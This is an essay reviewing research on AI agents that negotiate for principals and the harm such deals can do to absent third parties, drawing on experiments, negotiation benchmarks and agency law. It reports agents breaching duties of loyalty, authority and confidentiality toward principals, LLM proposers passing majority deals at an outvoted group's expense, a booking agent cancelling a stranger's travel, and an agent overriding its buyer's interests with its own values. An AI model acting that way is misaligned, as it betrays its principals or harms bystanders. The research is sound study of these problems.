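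People do not seem to apply a lower standard when someone delegates a decision to a machine. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate eleven ways for a dictator to split £10 with a recipient. Half read that a person had chosen the split, and half read that the person had left the choice to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by guessing the most common answer, so the ratings show what people believe others consider appropriate.

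People rated the equal split highest in both versions, but they rated every split that gave the recipient £7 or less as less appropriate when a model had chosen it. The gap was widest when the recipient got £4, at 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. It was almost as wide for the equal split, so some of the disapproval seems to be about using a model at all.

A second experiment asked 1,505 Americans how appropriate it was for a responder to refuse various offers. They rated refusals by a model acting for someone about as appropriate as refusals by a person, so people seem willing to let an agent use its principal's veto. Both experiments involved only two players, so we don't know whether people would want the agent to use that veto for an outsider.

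### Gains at an absent party's expense

Two sides can sometimes both gain by taking from someone outside the negotiation. Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School uses the term "parasitic value creation" for negotiators' tendency to focus so narrowly on shared benefits that they overlook the harm to outsiders. The Program on Negotiation's *Dealmaking* gives the example of two cancer drugs that Merck sold to a smaller firm, Ovation. Merck kept manufacturing the drugs, and Ovation raised their prices at least tenfold. Both companies gained, and Merck avoided the bad publicity of raising the prices itself.

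The sale also made the harm harder to see. In an experiment modelled on the case, people were more forgiving of a price rise that followed a sale than of a much smaller direct one. Another group, who saw both versions side by side, did recognise the indirect rise as an ethical problem.

*Pay-for-Monopoly?* (Rafiq and Bazerman, 2019) describes another arrangement, in which the maker of a branded drug pays a generic producer to stay out of the market, usually by overpaying it in an unrelated agreement. The US Federal Trade Commission has often argued that such deals restrict trade at consumers' expense.

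Suppose a branded drug earns $100 million a year without competition, while competition would leave its maker with $40 million and the generic producer with $20 million. Both companies would sign a deal that pays the generic producer between $20 million and $60 million, because both would be better off. Together they would gain $40 million, which would come from buyers who would otherwise have paid less. Two AI agents could find this deal just by doing what their principals asked.

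### When sparing outsiders costs nothing

In the drug cases, the companies profited from the harm. *Thinking Beyond the Bargaining Table* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead studied whether negotiators help absent parties when they can do so without giving anything up. In one experiment, 31 pairs of students bargained face to face over eight goods. They could see what each outcome was worth to the absent parties, but had to learn each other's priorities by talking.

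For four of the goods, the two negotiators could both gain by trading concessions. For the other four, one negotiator's gain was always the other's loss, but the absent parties' total depended on who won which good. Stone and iron were two of these:

| How the negotiators settle stone and iron | Each negotiator gets | Absent parties get in total |
|---|---|---|
| Split both evenly | 280 | 800 |
| A wins iron, B wins stone | 280 | 960 |
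| A wins stone, B wins iron | 280 | 640 |

The negotiators had no selfish reason to prefer any of these results, so even slight concern for the absent parties should have led them to the second.

On average, the pairs earned 2,836 points for themselves and 2,741 for the absent parties. Both totals could range from 2,400 to 3,040. Settling every good at random would have given each side an average of 2,720. The pairs achieved more than a third of the possible improvement over chance for themselves, but only about 6% for the absent parties. With 31 pairs, the gain for the absent parties is too small to distinguish from luck.

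The students apparently did not use what they knew about the absent parties, even though the researchers had told them they might be invited to negotiate with those parties six months later. The students do not seem to have wanted to hurt them.

In a further experiment with 105 pairs, the gap disappeared when the absent parties benefited from the same things as the negotiators, but persisted when their interests were opposed.

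An AI agent that considers only its principal's payoff would also be indifferent between the three ways of settling stone and iron. It might choose the one that lowers the absent parties' payoff by 160 points because it came first in a list.

### Three representatives and a single offer

Some outsiders could have an agent of their own. Ali tested a version of this in which a language model played three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One of them, the proposer, made a single final offer, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

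In the first study, GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Each game had eight possible plans, only one of which would leave all three groups better off. The model played each game under majority rule and under unanimity, with two versions of the messages that representatives saw before the final offer, which gave 24 outcomes for each rule.

| Voting rule | Offers passed | Passed at one group's expense | No agreement |
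|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Unanimity | 2 | 0 | 22 |

Majority rule left the outvoted group in much the same position as the excluded third person in Agranov and colleagues' experiments. Its representative could argue and vote, but the other two did not need its consent. Under unanimity, every representative had a veto and no group lost points, but this was usually because the veto prevented any deal. The compromise that would have helped everyone reached a vote in only two of the 24 cases, and the two representatives who could make counteroffers never suggested it.

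Ali then examined why compromises failed to reach a vote. These experiments used Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba. Every game required unanimity and had only four plans. Before the proposer made an offer, the representative whose group stood to lose most from the proposer's favourite plan could publicly request a different one. The table shows the payoffs in one game.

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group | Groups that gain |
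|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, the request | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| P2, the offer | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| P3, the fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| P4 | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

The proposer offered P2, under which the requesting group would have lost 9 points. That group's representative voted no, so everyone received the fallback. The proposer's group ended up with 41 points. P4 would have given it 57 and left the others better off too.

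In the main experiment, two copies of the proposer played each of 60 games. Both saw the payoffs, the request and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also saw the number of groups that would gain from each plan,

G(p) = the number of groups i for which uᵢ(p) > uᵢ(s),

where uᵢ(p) is group i's payoff under plan p and uᵢ(s) is its fallback.

Agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 of 60 without this number to 31 of 60 with it, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.8 to 58.5). The voters never saw the counts. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the requesting group's representative vetoed all 83 that would have reduced its group's points.

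These results look more like poor foresight than lack of concern. Without the counts, the proposer offered its own group's favourite plan in 54 games and lost the vote every time. Picking one of the four plans at random would have put a mutual gain to the vote about half the time. The proposer did far worse than that without the counts, and only about as well with them. Accepting the other side's request would have worked in all 60 games, because the other side always requested a plan that helped everyone.

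With the counts, the proposer chose the requested plan 17 times and the compromise that gave its own group more 14 times. A selfish proposer who understood the veto would always have chosen the compromise. The model may just have picked any plan marked with a 3.

Unlike Z, the outvoted and overlooked groups each had a representative who could speak and vote, and in the Qwen games that vote was a veto. If the requesting group in the example had no vote, the other two could pass P2 and leave it with 33 points.

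Counting winners would not help Z in the 120-point game either. Every allowed proposal gives all three players more than a refusal does, so (110, 5, 5) and (40, 40, 40) both score 3. The count can reveal that someone will lose from a deal, but not that someone will gain almost nothing.

Better foresight could also hurt people without a veto. In another test, Ali gave GPT-4.1 the counts and told it to assume that representatives vote for gains and against losses. Under unanimity, it proposed the compromise in nine of 12 conflict games, up from one, although nobody voted on these offers. Under majority rule, however, the same advice can help a proposer identify which group it can leave out without losing the vote.

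### What negotiation benchmarks leave out

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) presents a benchmark, a standard set of test problems for comparing models, that covers agents negotiating for a person over matters such as refunds, medical bills and rental deposits. It tests five duties that human agents legally owe their principals: to stay loyal, keep within their authority, protect confidences, be candid and pursue the principal's interests diligently.

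A model passes a scenario if it reaches the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The 17 models in the test passed between 6% and 75% of scenarios, and 48% of the agreements they made breached at least one duty. So many agents are unreliable even towards the person they are supposed to serve.

None of the measures covers harm to an outsider. The scenarios include deals with roommates and subletters, which could easily affect other people in the building, but those effects would not change a model's score. Liu compares the benchmark with five others on eight features, including whether the agent acts for a principal and whether the other side uses pressure tactics, but none of the eight covers effects on outsiders.

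Benchmarks that score both sides can have the same gap. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) analysed 9,840 negotiations in which one model bought goods and another sold them. They measured how much value the buyer and seller created together, how they divided it, and whether either accepted a loss. The most capable models captured 98.9% of the possible joint gains, compared with 91.0% for the weakest group.

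In that game, more value for the buyer and seller is an improvement because the game includes nobody else. In a market like the one for branded and generic drugs, this kind of score would reward agents for finding a pay-for-delay deal, and more capable agents might find one more often.

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest an addition to benchmarks. To test whether an agent considers outsiders, a benchmark could include choices that make no difference to the principal but a large difference to an outsider, and compare the outsider's result with what random choices would give. To measure what the agent would sacrifice for outsiders, a second set of scenarios could require the principal to give up a known amount to spare the outsider.

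Outsiders may also have trouble objecting afterwards. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, including research papers, technical documentation and governance frameworks. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 of them. Only one document, which dealt with the design of AI systems in general, clearly described how an affected person could challenge an action and get it reviewed.

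Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The user who gave the order can read the agent's log, but the passenger may not know that an agent was involved.

The audit covers only what the documents describe, so it does not show how the systems behave, and companies may have complaint procedures that the documents leave out. The researchers chose the documents for their detail, and one main coder classified them. Even so, a few doubtful classifications could not explain the gap between 30 and one.

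### Loyalty and its limits

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, offers a good argument for loyalty. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that an agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their relationship. No principal can list every wish in advance. If you send someone to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and they find them for $9,000, you should not need a written rule to stop them from keeping the difference.

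Riedl and Desai apply the same principle to an agent's values. In one example, an AI agent has to buy a phonograph for under $500 and finds two sellers with identical products. It buys from the more expensive seller because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty. Riedl and Desai consider this disloyal because the agent put its own values ahead of the buyer's interests. By the same reasoning, an agent that quietly gave part of its principal's money to an outsider would also be disloyal.

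Permission to consider other interests is also easy to abuse. A shopping platform could tell its agent to favour certain sellers, and the user might never learn that a cheaper offer existed. A strict duty of loyalty to the user forbids this, but a platform could try to justify it under a vague duty to balance everyone's interests.

Riedl and Desai allow an exception for actions that break the law. This leaves outsiders exposed to harm from actions that are legal or whose legality is still disputed. Critics of Merck's sale to Ovation, for example, objected that it was ethically questionable, not that it was illegal.

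The "third parties" that agency law protects are the people the agent deals with. A seller who does not know that the buyer is only an agent can hold that agent to the contract. If the principal made the agent appear to have authority, the seller can hold the principal to the contract. In the three-person game, these rules would protect Y, but Z would have to rely on other laws, such as competition law.

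OpenAI's rules for its models have also focused on the people who give instructions. Riedl and Desai describe the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave. That version ranked the platform's instructions first, then developers', then users', with the remaining guidelines last. Outsiders give no instructions, so they had no place in that order, although other rules could still limit harm to them. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026. Its foundation is now faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries, and harm minimization is another of its five values. These two values can conflict when sparing an outsider harm would cost the user money.

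The case for limits starts with consent, because X and Y have the right to accept losses for themselves but not for Z. Delegation also makes it easier for principals to avoid thinking about Z, and if both sides use agents, perhaps no human considers who else will be affected.

Loyalty to a principal may require some concern for outsiders, because the principal may want more from a deal than money. Agency law lets an agent fill gaps in its instructions according to what it reasonably believes the principal wants. Most people who ask for a cheap flight do not want the agent to cancel a stranger's booking to get it. More than half of the *Die Zeit* readers proposed an equal split among all three players, so an agent that proposed (600, 500, 100) for one of them would have misrepresented what that reader wanted.

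Much of the disagreement disappears when negotiators can help the outsider without giving anything up. The phonograph buyer lost money, but neither negotiator in the stone and iron example would have lost anything by choosing the result that gave the absent parties 960 points.

When helping the outsider does leave the principal with less, the agent can describe the choice to the principal and ask what to do. In Liu's benchmark, asking uses only one of the agent's ten turns. In practice it also takes the user's time, and frequent questions would defeat the purpose of delegation. Asking also makes it harder for principals to leave a selfish choice to someone else. If the principal then chooses to harm the outsider, the agent still needs a rule about which instructions to refuse.

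### A veto, a representative, disclosure or an instruction

The evidence for possible remedies comes from quite different experiments, and none of them tested all four in the same game.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A veto for the outsider | Qwen's representatives blocked every offer that harmed their group | Deals that would help everyone can fail too |
| A representative without a veto | GPT-4.1's representatives could not stop 15 harmful majority deals | Someone must choose, instruct and pay the representative |
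| Disclosure to the negotiators | Students with full information did little better than chance for absent parties | Gathering the information and protecting confidences |
| An instruction to consider outsiders | A prompt improved results for absent parties in negotiations between people | The principal may have to accept less |

A veto is the most reliable protection against a loss, because it works even if nobody else cares about the outsider. It is practical when a deal affects a few identifiable people, such as the other tenants in a shared flat, but much less so for a drug's future patients, who are numerous and partly unknown. Each extra veto is another chance for a deal to fail, and someone with a veto can hold out for a large payment. A weak veto may not help, because Handgraaf and colleagues found that people with a little power could do worse than those with none.

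A representative can speak for people who are too numerous to take part, and an AI agent could do this cheaply. In the experiments on dictator games, recipients got more when they could ask for a share. But Ali's proposers mostly ignored requests. Without the counts, Qwen's proposer chose the requested plan in only four of 60 games, although the representative making the request could veto any other plan. A representative who can only make requests would probably need a proposer that responds to them more, or a human principal who reads them.

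The effect of disclosure depends on who receives the information and what they can do with it. Payoff tables alone did little to make the students help absent parties. The simple count of winners had a much larger effect on Qwen's proposer, but the losing group in that game had a veto, so the information also helped the proposer get a deal. Nobody has shown that the same count would help a group that cannot vote.

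Telling outsiders about a deal is useful only if they can respond, such as through a complaint or a legal claim. It can also harm the principal if it reveals the worst terms the principal would accept. In one of Liu's tests, a simple rule-based agent lost all of its gains after adding one sentence that revealed those terms. A notice to outsiders should therefore describe how the deal affects them without revealing what either side would have accepted.

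The easiest remedy to try is an instruction. In their last experiment, Zhang and colleagues prompted negotiators to think about how everyone's outcomes depended on one another. The negotiators then neglected absent parties less, and results improved for everyone involved, including the negotiators.

It is uncertain whether a prompt would do the same for AI agents. Among the factors varied in Liang and Xu's negotiations, the patience that prompts assigned to each agent explained 90% of the variation in how buyers and sellers divided the gains. But Liu found that prompting did not substantially improve one model's faithfulness to its principal. Neither study tested an instruction about outsiders, and a principal who wants a better deal could delete such an instruction.

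The wording of an agent's instructions also matters, because different ideas of what outsiders deserve can lead to different deals. Suppose the requesting group in Ali's example had no vote. An agent told never to leave an outsider worse off than the fallback would reject P2 and choose P4. The outsider gets 14 more points under P4 than under P2, while the proposer's group gets 20 fewer and the third group gets 21 fewer.

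In the Program on Negotiation's article, Bazerman advises asking whether an agreement creates a net gain for society. P2 passes that test, with a total of 181 points compared with 125 for the fallback and 154 for P4. An agent that followed this advice could therefore accept P2 even though the outsider loses 9 points.

If the groups could transfer points, compensating the outsider would be better than either choice. Moving 15 points from the proposer's group to the outsider under P2 would give (62, 48, 71), which is better for all three groups than P4. An outsider with a veto could demand this transfer, but one without a veto would depend on the principal or the agent to offer it.
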